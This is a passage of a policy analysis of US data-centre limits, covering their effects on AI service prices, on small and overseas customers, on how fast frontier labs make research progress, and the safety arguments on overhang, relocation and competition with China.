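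If a lab's services would have grown 4.6-fold and a limit cut the final amount by 40%, they would still grow almost 2.8-fold. The effect on prices depends on how fast demand grows. If demand at constant prices grows by a factor *D* and supply by a factor *S*, the price is multiplied by (*D*/*S*)^(1/*e*). With *e* = 1 and no growth in demand, the price would fall by 78% without the limit and by 64% with it. If demand grew tenfold, the price would rise to 2.2 times its starting level without the limit and to 3.6 times with it.

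Epoch AI roughly estimates that demand for tokens was growing tenfold as of May 2026, though the estimate rests on indirect evidence such as the number of tokens Google processes. On that estimate, a data-centre limit would worsen an existing price rise.

The estimate assumes that people keep using models of the same size, but they could switch to smaller ones, which keep catching up with the previous year's large models. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of those rates, less than three months of progress would offset a 1.67-fold price increase. Someone who is happy with the quality of last year's chatbot would probably still see its price fall, but a little later than without a limit. The three-month figure is somewhat optimistic, because part of the past fall in cost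 came from new chips, and a limit leaves fewer places to install them.

A software technique called speculative decoding also helps. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which raises a rack's output by 1.6 to 2 times in Epoch AI's analysis. Most large providers probably use it already, so they can't count on the same gain again in a shortage.

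People who run agents have less room to economise. An agent may have to reread a long document or a large codebase at every step, and long inputs take up far more of a chip's time and memory. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second in response to short requests, but only 500 million when each request came with 128,000 tokens of input. Capacity was sufficient for everyone's ordinary chats, so a shortage would mostly raise the price of long tasks on the best models. The 2026 limits applied to roughly those tasks.

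### Who loses first

Free users have the least protection from limits on access, because a company loses no fees when it turns them away. Google limited free access to its Gemini 3 model after a surge in demand in November 2025, before the main shortage began. If companies raise prices instead, people who can't pass the cost on will leave first. *State of AI* finds that hobbyists are very sensitive to cost, while businesses pay high prices for important work.

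Start-ups that rent their own chips had trouble finding any in early 2026. SemiAnalysis looked for clusters of 64 H100s or H200s, which is tiny by a frontier lab's standards, and half the providers it asked were sold out. Some large providers no longer rented out single servers. Smaller AI companies were signing contracts of more than four years and paying over 20% in advance, which a university group with a one-year grant could hardly do.

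Small customers also paid more than large ones for the same chips. Until November, SpaceX charged them $15 to $15.50 an hour for each Nvidia Blackwell GPU. It then cut the price to between $10 and $12, about what it charged Anthropic and Google for large blocks. The premium of roughly 40% ended once chips were easier to find.

Poorer countries have very little compute of their own. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. Most countries therefore buy AI from abroad. A $20 subscription already takes a larger share of a typical income in Kenya than in California, and a price rise or a smaller allowance would put it out of reach for more people. An American limit would also affect poorer countries without giving them a say, though it would spare some of them data centres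 that might otherwise have moved there.

### Whether limits favour incumbents

One argument against data-centre limits is that they protect whoever already has capacity. The 2026 rental market partly supports this. AI labs sign most of the four- and five-year contracts, often for 50 MW or more at a time. SemiAnalysis found that they were also renewing contracts for their old H100 and H200 clusters, which kept those chips from smaller buyers, so even a newcomer with enough money could have found nothing to rent.

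Scarcity can also be profitable. If *e* is 0.5, a 40% cut across the industry raises customers' total spending by two-thirds, and the money goes to the companies with working chips. A rule like New York's, which blocks new sites but lets existing ones carry on, adds to these companies' advantage.

But having chips has not been enough to win customers. SpaceX had enough chips to lease a whole data centre to a competitor, yet few software engineers mentioned its Grok model in Gergely's February survey of the tools they use. Anthropic began 2026 with about a third less compute than OpenAI, but its revenue still grew so fast that it ran out of compute.

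A lab's long contracts may not protect it either if the data centres are still unbuilt. Patience reports that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline for a lease. Up to $44.6 billion of capacity from another supplier, Nscale, depends on financing it has yet to find. A broad limit would make missed deadlines more common. A fast-growing lab relying on unfinished sites could then do worse than a slower-growing rival whose chips were already running.

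The argument is strongest for the owners of existing data centres. A few large cloud companies own most of the capacity Anthropic uses, and Patience expects this to give them considerable influence over Anthropic's costs, and so over its prices. Among AI developers, a limit would protect established companies from start-ups much more reliably than it would protect the market leader from its closest rival.

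### Whether open-weight and on-device models fill the gap

When a lab caps its own models, customers can turn to open-weight ones from other suppliers. These trailed the best closed models by only about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In a later version of their paper, Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models also cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones.

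Most customers still pay for closed models. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, at six times the price of open ones. Some customers need the extra quality or trust the supplier more, but others could probably switch. The typical token on OpenRouter comes from a model well short of the best available, so much ordinary work doesn't require a frontier model.

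However, large open models also need data centres, and SemiAnalysis lists demand for these models among the causes of the 2026 shortage. Their prices may even be more sensitive to rents than those of closed models. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 sells for close to what it costs to run, while OpenAI keeps about half the price of its models as gross margin. If running costs rose by 40%, the seller of Kimi would have to charge about 40% more to avoid a loss. OpenAI could keep its prices unchanged and still have a gross margin of about 30%.

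Models that run on a phone or laptop don't need a data centre to answer requests, but they have to be small. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes, far more than a phone's memory can hold. A small model can summarise an email or translate a menu without an internet connection. That would partly make up for the loss of a free chatbot for people with a suitable device, but it won't replace an agent that works on a large program for hours.

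The devices are also getting more expensive. Heim expects phone prices to rise in 2027 because AI chips use so much of the world's memory. A data-centre limit might ease this, since AI companies with nowhere to install new chips would buy less memory, leaving more for phones and laptops.

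## How far frontier training is delayed

A lab short of computing capacity may fall behind if it cuts the share it uses for research. It may have to make its final training runs smaller, run fewer experiments to find out which ideas work, or give its staff fewer AI agents to write code and carry out tests. The final runs are the easiest of these to protect.

### How much compute a final run takes

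Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of research spending on compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The Chinese companies' total research spending comes from their published accounts. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the runs by converting the number of calculations used to train each released model into chip-hours, priced at $1.50 to $3.00 each. They compared each period's spending with models released a quarter later, because a lab pays for a model's research some months before the release.

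MiniMax's share is the least certain. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of the company's estimated training cost, and it may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. The percentages are also based on spending. Chips sit idle more during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers fix bugs, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the calculations than of the spending. OpenAI's figure is for 2024, and its mix of spending may have changed since.

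In the worked example, the lab planned 50 units for research, and at these shares its final runs would take 5 to 11 of them. If research fell to 30 units, the lab could still keep every final run at full size, but the rest of its research would fall from 39–45 units to 19–25. That is a cut of 44% to 52%, compared with 40% if the lab shrank everything equally.

These figures are averages over a year, but a training run needs all its chips at once. If the lab did all its final training in three months, it would need about 20 units during those months at OpenAI's share and about 45 at MiniMax's. Its 30 research units would cover the 20 but not the 45. To do the larger amount of training, it would have to either stop all other research and extend the training to four and a half months, or borrow chips that serve customers.

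Anthropic's recent training runs look easy to protect from delay. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan also said that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years.

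To do 10^26 calculations in 90 days, a lab needs about 43,000 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed. That is less than 4% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. At September's rental price of $3.28 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $300 million, or 3% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a real run might need two or three times as many, but that would still leave most of Anthropic's chips free.

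The statement about "most" models may not cover the largest ones. In the same LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute without contradicting it. He guesses that a run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 calculations. At the same speed, that would occupy 650,000 H100s for 90 days, more than half of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic will have many more chips by January 2027, but a lab that lost 20% of its compute during a run of that size would find the run much harder to protect than a smaller one.

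### Bans on very large sites

A lab with enough chips for a training run still cannot do it if the chips must be in one place and no site is large enough. This would hardly matter for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of compute to power, 43,000 H100s need about 48 MW of IT power, or a little over 60 MW for the whole facility. A developer who built a 49 MW site to stay under New York's threshold could do the same run in just under four months instead of three. A run of 1.5 × 10^27 calculations would need almost a gigawatt with the same chips, or about 19 sites of 49 MW each.

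Several sites can train one model together if the connections between them are fast enough. In the usual method, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and works on different examples. After every step, the groups average their changes, and each applies the average to its copy. If the model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each change takes up two bytes, the groups have to exchange about 2 terabytes at every step. A link that carries 10 terabits a second can send that in 1.6 seconds, which is tolerable if a step takes 20 seconds. A 100-gigabit link would need almost three minutes, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

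The distance between data centres matters little, because it delays a signal by only a few milliseconds. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Sites with slower links can each train their own copy of the model for many steps before averaging the copies. This reduces the traffic between sites, but the copies diverge between averages, so the model usually learns somewhat less from the same amount of computation.

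Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. A distant site can receive the latest version of the model, use it to generate attempts at problems, and send them back as text, which is tiny compared with the model. As labs move more of their training to reinforcement learning, a limit on the size of each site becomes easier to avoid.

Dividing a training run among sites doesn't add chips or power, so it doesn't help with a cap on total capacity. Each extra site is also another place where a power fault or a slow link can delay the whole run, which is probably manageable with three campuses and difficult with 19. A ban on new large sites would therefore most hinder a lab that has no large campus already and can't get fast links between smaller ones. A lab with access to an existing gigawatt-scale campus could keep training there, and could do larger runs after installing newer chips,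 unless the ban also covered upgrades.

### Fewer experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as a matter of trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers without compute can't find out whether their ideas are any good, and compute is wasted without researchers to think of something worth running. To put numbers on this he uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who set it out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

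software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress here means better algorithms, data and methods, which let a lab get a more capable model from the same amount of training. The exponents add up to one because Greenblatt assumes that doubling both a lab's compute and the speed at which its staff work would double its rate of progress. The split between 0.55 and 0.45 is his judgement, and he considers a split of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, with either exponent as the larger one.

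If labour stays the same and research compute is 20% lower all year, progress runs at 0.8^0.45, or about 90%, of its normal pace. The lab does in 52 weeks what it would otherwise have done in 47. The table shows the results for 20% and 40% cuts, both with this exponent and with Greenblatt's alternative exponents.

| Exponent on compute | 20% less research compute | 40% less research compute |
|---|---|---|
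| 0.3 | 6% slower (3 weeks lost) | 14% slower (7 weeks lost) |
| 0.45 | 10% slower (5 weeks lost) | 21% slower (11 weeks lost) |
| 0.7 | 14% slower (8 weeks lost) | 30% slower (16 weeks lost) |

If the example lab cuts services and research equally, it loses about five weeks a year. If it cuts only research so that customers are unaffected, it loses 11 weeks. If it also keeps its final training runs at full size, it has to cut its other research more deeply and loses 12 to 15 weeks.

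Those are weeks of software progress, which is only part of AI progress. Greenblatt guesses that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from larger training runs. A lab that loses five weeks of software progress but doesn't shrink its final run therefore loses a little over three weeks of overall progress.

Shrinking the final run by 20% would add about two weeks to the delay. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that labs could keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. On that trend, a lab would have reached the smaller run's size seven weeks earlier. Growth in training compute accounts for a third of progress, so losing seven weeks of it would delay overall progress by a little over two weeks.

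### Testing the formula

Greenblatt's formula assumes that labour and compute can replace each other fairly smoothly. With fewer chips, researchers can spend longer choosing which experiments to run, or learn more from each result. But there may be a point where no amount of careful thought makes up for a test that nobody ran. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A more general formula allows it to vary:

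progress = (0.55 × *L*^*ρ* + 0.45 × *C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (σ − 1)/σ

*L* and *C* are labour and research compute as fractions of what the lab would have had. As σ approaches 1, this becomes Greenblatt's formula. When σ is 0.5, a 20% cut in compute slows progress by 10% and a 40% cut by 23%, close to the results from Greenblatt's formula. When σ is 0.2, the slowdowns are still only 12% and 29%. If labour and compute can't replace each other at all, progress falls by the full 20% or 40%. So for a shortfall of the size in the example, the exponents matter more than σ unless σ is very close to zero.

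There is little direct evidence on σ. Greenblatt thinks his version is roughly right for changes in labour or compute of up to about thirtyfold. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, uses the same exponents with data on how much code Anthropic's staff produce, and concludes that σ between coding and other research work is at least 0.5. This is only weak evidence about σ between labour and compute, because researchers can quickly switch from coding to planning but can't use spare time to replace chips.

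A lab could also save compute by making each experiment smaller, which works better for some ideas than others. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Their largest runs used 10^19 calculations, a ten-millionth of 10^26. They found that better data had made training 12.0 times more efficient over those years, and better model designs 3.7 times. Some of the improvement from data evidently shows up in very small experiments.

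Patel and Han warn, however, that careful selection of data may matter less for large models. They also think the main value of research on model design was to make larger amounts of compute usable at all, for example by stopping big runs from becoming unstable. A lab may need big experiments to test such ideas, and they are of little use if it can't increase the size of its runs.

A limit on training compute could also reduce the benefit of new algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to estimate by how much. In his example, a year's new algorithms make training about three times more efficient if the lab also triples the size of its run, and 2.5 times more efficient if the run stays the same size. He expects the real effect to be small too, because he thinks labs measure their algorithmic progress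 every few months, before training compute has grown much.

### Fewer AI agents doing research

Labour in Greenblatt's formula includes the work of AI agents, which run on the same kinds of chips as experiments. If a shortage cuts both labour and research compute by 20%, progress slows by 20% and the lab loses ten weeks of progress in a year. Whether labour falls that much depends on how much of it AI provides.

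Estimates of how much AI raises AI researchers' productivity vary widely and have risen fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from its research teams, in which the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Greenblatt was sceptical and guessed that AI was worth about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times faster. By November, Cotra thought the figure might be about ten, though she calls this very uncertain (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

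A speed-up of 1.55 can be treated roughly as one unit of human work plus 0.55 units of AI work. Cutting the AI work by 20% reduces total labour by only 7%. Combined with a 20% cut in research compute, this sets the lab back about seven weeks in a year. If the speed-up is tenfold, AI does nine-tenths of the work, so the same cuts reduce total labour by 18% and set the lab back nearly ten weeks. The same limit therefore delays a lab more once it has automated more of its research.

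In practice, a lab would probably not cut agents and experiments equally. It could move chips to whichever was holding up the work and drop the agents' least useful tasks first, so ten weeks is probably the upper end for a 20% cut.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on what drives a lab's research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed training compute, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably played a larger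 role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

The doubling is uncertain. METR measured it mainly with Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmark results, and its estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Outsiders also can't check the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

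Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic sped up but disputes how much of the speedup is due to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the lab has a strong incentive to expand its research compute at the same rate. By Greenblatt's formula, AI labour would then account for 55% of the joint effect and the additional compute for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% this way gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute.

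METR's finding on training compute doesn't contradict him, because a lab can run many more experiments without making its training runs grow any faster. Ruling out training compute therefore doesn't rule out research compute.

However, he is inferring from Anthropic's incentives, and the company hasn't published its research compute. Its total compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was 2.2 times the average for the previous two quarters. That fits a rapid expansion of research, but the bill also covers customers' use and reflects higher prices. The high price of short-term compute weakens his argument somewhat. If additional chips cost much more than the ones Anthropic already had, it would probably have bought fewer than the formula implies, and AI labour would deserve more of the credit.

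The two explanations lead to quite different estimates of the speed-up from AI. Cotra reasons that if labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour has sped up, the labour speed-up must be the square of the increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. A two- to threefold increase in that rate would therefore require a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. If Anthropic expanded its experiment compute by the same factor as labour, a two- to threefold speed-up would be enough.

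Judging a data-centre limit depends mainly on estimating what would have happened if Anthropic had been unable to add research compute. Greenblatt's formula gives a doubling of progress if labour and compute both double, but only a 46% increase if labour alone doubles. On Tadepalli's account, a limit could have prevented about half of the speed-up.

METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding as well. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Even if the finding is right, METR examined a company that could still buy and rent more chips. A strict limit on data centres could create a bottleneck that did not exist in October.

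### What a one-year freeze would cost

When a limit delays one lab by ten weeks but doesn't affect its rivals, the frontier may hardly be delayed, because another lab can release the next model on time. The delayed lab can then catch up partly by copying. Denain and Wu describe how followers spend less on experiments by reading publications, training on a leader's outputs or simply learning that something is possible. They find only mixed support for this in the spending figures, since MiniMax put a larger share of its research compute into final runs than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's.

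A freeze on the whole industry would hold back the leaders too. Kwa says compute is tripling every year. If a lab's research compute stayed flat for a year instead of tripling, the lab would end the year with a third of the compute it would otherwise have had. The gap opens gradually, so by Greenblatt's formula the lab would lose about 11 weeks over the year, or between 8 and 16 with his alternative exponents. If labour fell as far behind as compute, the lab would lose about 20 weeks.

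These figures all fit the view that a year's freeze delays frontier training by only months. People who hold this view can point to Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that progress may keep speeding up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Labs can also improve the software around a finished model, such as the tools an agent uses, and testing those changes takes far less compute than training a new model.

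But Kaplan and McCandlish were talking about the size of training runs, and a freeze would also limit the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is the central argument for treating research compute as the main lever on AI progress, and Tadepalli concludes from it that rules should restrict research compute. His conclusion is compatible with algorithms driving progress if most good algorithms come from large numbers of experiments.

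The delay would keep growing after the freeze ended if the lab's compute stayed a year behind. In the second year, the lab would work at about 61% of the pace it would have had without the freeze and could lose another 20 weeks. The total delay should not exceed a year, because at worst the lab would do everything one year late. If companies could quickly install the chips they had been unable to use, the delay would stop growing much sooner. Part of the disagreement about freezes is therefore about how fast construction would recover.

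The larger disagreement is about whether AI labour can make up for missing compute. Under Greenblatt's main exponents, a lab that lost two-thirds of its research compute would need about 2.5 times as much labour to offset the loss. That is a large increase, but it may be achievable if AI's contribution really went from 1.55 to ten within a year. The lab would need 1.6 times as much labour if the exponent on compute were 0.3, and 13 times as much if it were 0.7.

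The ease of substituting labour for compute also matters far more here than it did for a 20% cut. If σ is close to 1, better AI researchers would probably make up for most of a freeze. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour could not bring the lab above 74% of its normal pace, because it would have far more ideas than it could test. At 0.5 or lower, limiting research compute should therefore remain an effective way to slow progress even after AI does most of the research.

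Labs could provide better evidence on σ without waiting for a freeze. They could give some research teams less compute for a few months, leave their access to AI agents unchanged, and measure how much less those teams discovered. Past data would also help if a lab's AI agents improved sharply in a quarter when it couldn't get more chips for experiments. The lab's rate of progress in that quarter would show whether AI labour had made up for the lack of additional chips.

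## Safety gains and safety costs

The 20% shortfall in the example sets a lab back about five weeks a year if the lab cuts services and research equally. A one-year freeze might set it back 11 to 20 weeks. Most people who worry about advanced AI want its development to slow, but many oppose limits on data centres. They disagree about how much a limit slows AI and whether this kind of slowdown would make anyone safer.

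### What the safety case depends on

The main argument for a limit is that it gives people time. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is slow work, and so is legislation. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, reasons that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI will not destroy humanity. (He works at Anthropic but writes for himself.)

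The delay from data-centre limits is useful only if safety work slows down less than the rest of AI research. If a shortage slows both by 10%, AI reaches each level of capability later, but with no more safety research done by then. The gain comes from work that needs few chips, such as drafting laws and training inspectors, and from safety teams that keep their chips while others lose theirs. Someone also has to do this work, and Purser, writing in Asterisk, asks what Congress would do with the time. Purser would rather Congress funded a stronger federal institute to evaluate frontier models.

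AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that extra time helps safety researchers more when very dangerous models are close, because they then have more powerful models to study and know better what to prepare for. Lawmakers would struggle to time a permit pause for that period, because it would not affect compute until a year or more later.

A limit could also reduce how many copies of powerful systems run at once, because every copy needs chips. Masley, who is known for rebutting exaggerated claims about data centres' environmental effects, suggests that controlling hundreds of thousands of genius-level agents might be like having nuclear weapons. Running fewer copies helps if the danger depends on numbers like that, but it does much less to stop a criminal who needs only one capable agent. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so at that pace a 20% cut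 undoes less than eight weeks of growth. The remaining chips can also run a more dangerous model as soon as a lab has trained one.

Supporters of limits also value data centres because governments can see them and stop them. A gigawatt campus gives off heat that satellites can detect, which makes it easier to find than an algorithm that fits on a memory stick. Masley thinks frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen sites. *The Closing Window*, a June 2026 report from MIRI, a research institute that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI, warns that governments may no longer have this ability if they later want to use it.

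A building permit gives officials weak control over AI training because it usually lets them stop construction but not a training run. To make oversight easier, a limit also has to keep compute in a few large places. New York's 50 MW threshold instead gives developers a reason to build several 49 MW sites, which inspectors would find harder to track than one campus.

Political momentum is the remaining argument. A director of the campaign group Food & Water Watch told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the idea of a national moratorium when the group called for one in October 2025. By the following March, about a dozen states and dozens of cities and counties were considering pauses. Krueger (2026) reports in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that 40 of 41 data-centre ballot measures went against the industry in November. He also points to a September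 bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

This argument works only if voters who object to the buildings go on to support rules for AI itself. Krueger, who founded a non-profit that warns the public about AI, cites polls in which Americans favour a pause in AI development. Masley replies that few opponents of data centres give AI safety as their reason, which fits Gallup's results. Both can be right, since someone may oppose a local site because of the noise and also tell a pollster that AI should slow down. But that doesn't mean she will base her vote on AI development once the site is gone.

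### The overhang argument

The best-known safety objection to a pause is that it could make later progress dangerously fast. The argument goes like this:

1. A rule limits the compute that labs can use.
2. Meanwhile, chips, powered buildings or better algorithms accumulate that labs can't yet put to use.
3. The rule ends suddenly, or labs find a way round it.
4. Labs bring the accumulated stock into use within months.
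5. AI improves much faster than usual, from a level at which mistakes are already dangerous.

The accumulated stock is called a compute overhang. AI Impacts, a research group, concludes that rapid progress follows only if the rule ends abruptly (or labs evade it) and labs can then largely catch up with where they would have been. Suppose a lab's compute normally triples every year:

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
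|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| One-year freeze, then the old growth rate | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One-year freeze, then full catch-up | 1 | 1 | 9 |

If the lab catches up fully, after two years it has the same compute it would have had anyway. The harm comes from fitting two years of growth into one, which leaves researchers and regulators less time to find problems at each level of compute. If growth instead resumes at the old rate, there is no jump and the lab stays a year behind.

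AI Impacts expects the actual outcome to fall between these cases. Full catch-up is unlikely because labs learn from each training run how to do the next one. A lab that stands still also misses revenue, staff and data that would have helped it grow.

Under data-centre limits, chips would pile up only if somebody kept buying them. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), notes that long contracts with fixed delivery dates could leave chips in warehouses without power. The quantities could be large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

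Companies replace servers every three to six years, so chips stored in a warehouse lose value quickly. If buyers expected a long freeze, they would cancel orders or send the chips abroad, and chipmakers would delay new factories. Growth would therefore resume slowly after the freeze. A short freeze is more likely to leave a stockpile, but only a few months' worth of chips.

Stockpiled chips can cause a sudden jump in computing capacity after a pause only if there are powered sites to run them. A permit pause mostly leaves empty land, which takes a year or two to build on, so capacity tends to resume growing at its old rate without catching up to where it would have been. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is different because it would also stop half-finished projects. About 25 GW of the US capacity due in 2027 is already under construction. If Congress froze those sites for a year while utilities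 kept adding power lines and chips kept arriving, developers could finish many of them within months of the bill's repeal. Of the measures in force or under debate, this one could leave the largest overhang of chips and sites that could quickly be put to use.

**Unused algorithms.** Labs can try most new algorithms immediately on the chips they have, so these algorithms improve AI during the limit and leave no unused gains for when it ends. Methods that help only in larger training runs are the exception. In Davidson's hypothetical example, these unused methods would improve training efficiency by a factor of only 1.2.

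*My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% to 80% for the share of AI progress that comes from algorithms. If all the missing compute returned at once after a one-year freeze, larger runs and more data would therefore supply at most 20% to 40% of a year's progress, or roughly two and a half to five months, which would still be an alarming jump. The algorithmic progress lost during the freeze would take longer to recover, because labs would first have to run the experiments they had missed.

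The overhang argument applies more strongly to a temporary ban on large training runs than to a data-centre limit. *We're Not Ready* warns of "extraordinarily fast progress" after a ban that leaves hardware and algorithms free to grow. Companies would keep filling data centres with working chips during the ban, and could use them for a huge run the day it ended. A data-centre limit slows the growth of the hardware itself, so it should create a much smaller overhang.

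History gives little guidance on whether pausing a technology leads to a jump afterwards. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for such jumps and found none. In a later discussion of that post, its author looked at warship tonnage between the world wars and found an apparent overhang in the US navy, and perhaps in the Italian navy, but not in those of the other great powers.

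Governments can reduce the risk by lifting a limit gradually, for instance by allowing a set number of gigawatts of new capacity each quarter. Local moratoriums already end at different times, which spreads out the recovery. A national halt that ended on a single day would need a plan for managing the recovery.

### Work that moves abroad

A strict American limit could send data centres to countries with less oversight. Purser expects this, and cites a projection that the Middle East's capacity will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about $550 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. In their ranking of ten countries by financial returns, the same delay moves the United States from second place to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland,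 Canada and India.

That list weakens the objection somewhat. Finland and Canada are not obviously worse places to oversee AI than Texas. The Gulf states might be, but the projected increase there of 2.3 GW over five years is much smaller than the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2027 alone. War has also raised the cost of building and insuring sites in the region.

Congress could still regulate American companies' models wherever the training took place, but it would lose leverage over the training site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can more easily inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk money into its territory.

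Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez answer the objection by proposing a ban on exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable safeguards. The Office of Sen. Sanders presents the ban as a way to stop a global race. Without export controls, chips that could no longer be installed in Ohio could go to Abu Dhabi. The ban would work only as long as American firms and their allies dominated chipmaking, and Purser warns that long-lasting controls encourage countries like China to become self-sufficient.

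### Whether China would catch up

China, the rival that opponents of limits mention most, has far less compute than the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI compute in 2025 and China had 14%. They expect China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be 1% to 2% of the American level. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

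If the United States stopped adding compute and China doubled its own every year, China would catch up in about two and a half years. China could not currently grow that fast using only its own chips. An American moratorium without export controls might remove this obstacle, because Nvidia would have chips left to sell to China. Masley is sceptical of most limits but makes an exception for a national moratorium with strict export controls.

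The gap between models is much narrower than the gap in compute. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026. A five-week delay would use up less than a third of that lead. A one-year freeze, which would cause a delay of 11 to 20 weeks, could use up most or all of it. These figures probably overstate the loss, because followers partly copy the leader and would also slow down a little if the leader slowed down.

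China could also catch up through better algorithms. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with 10% of a paused leader's compute would match it in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Algorithms may well be improving faster now, which would shorten both times. But these times apply only if the leader has stopped completely. Under a data-centre limit, American labs would keep improving their algorithms too, with five times the compute.

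A smaller lead could itself be dangerous. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a close race pressures democracies to cut corners on safety, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide accidents.

In reply to the race argument, Carlsmith says that two rivals may both do best by going slowly. In his illustration, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have a reason to race if the rival is racing, but if it is holding back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, so you have a strong reason to hold back too. The outcome depends largely on what each side expects the other to do.

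Events in 2026 were not very encouraging. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments to a slowdown from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A halt to construction would be more convincing than a statement because the country imposing it gives up a great deal, but China could welcome the chance to catch up.

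### Safety work in a shortage

Safety researchers also need chips to run experiments and, increasingly, AI agents. By Greenblatt's formula, 20% less research compute slows a lab by about 10%. If its safety team keeps all its compute, the lab does 11% more safety work for each step in capability. If the team loses 40% of its compute, the lab does 12% less safety work per step. A data-centre limit could therefore help or harm safety, depending on how the lab divides its remaining compute.

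Protecting the safety team would only slightly deepen the cut for other researchers. If safety research took 5 of the example lab's 50 research units, sparing it would mean a 22% cut for the others instead of 20%. A lab under pressure from rivals might still choose not to protect the team, and neither New York's order nor the Sanders bill would require it to.

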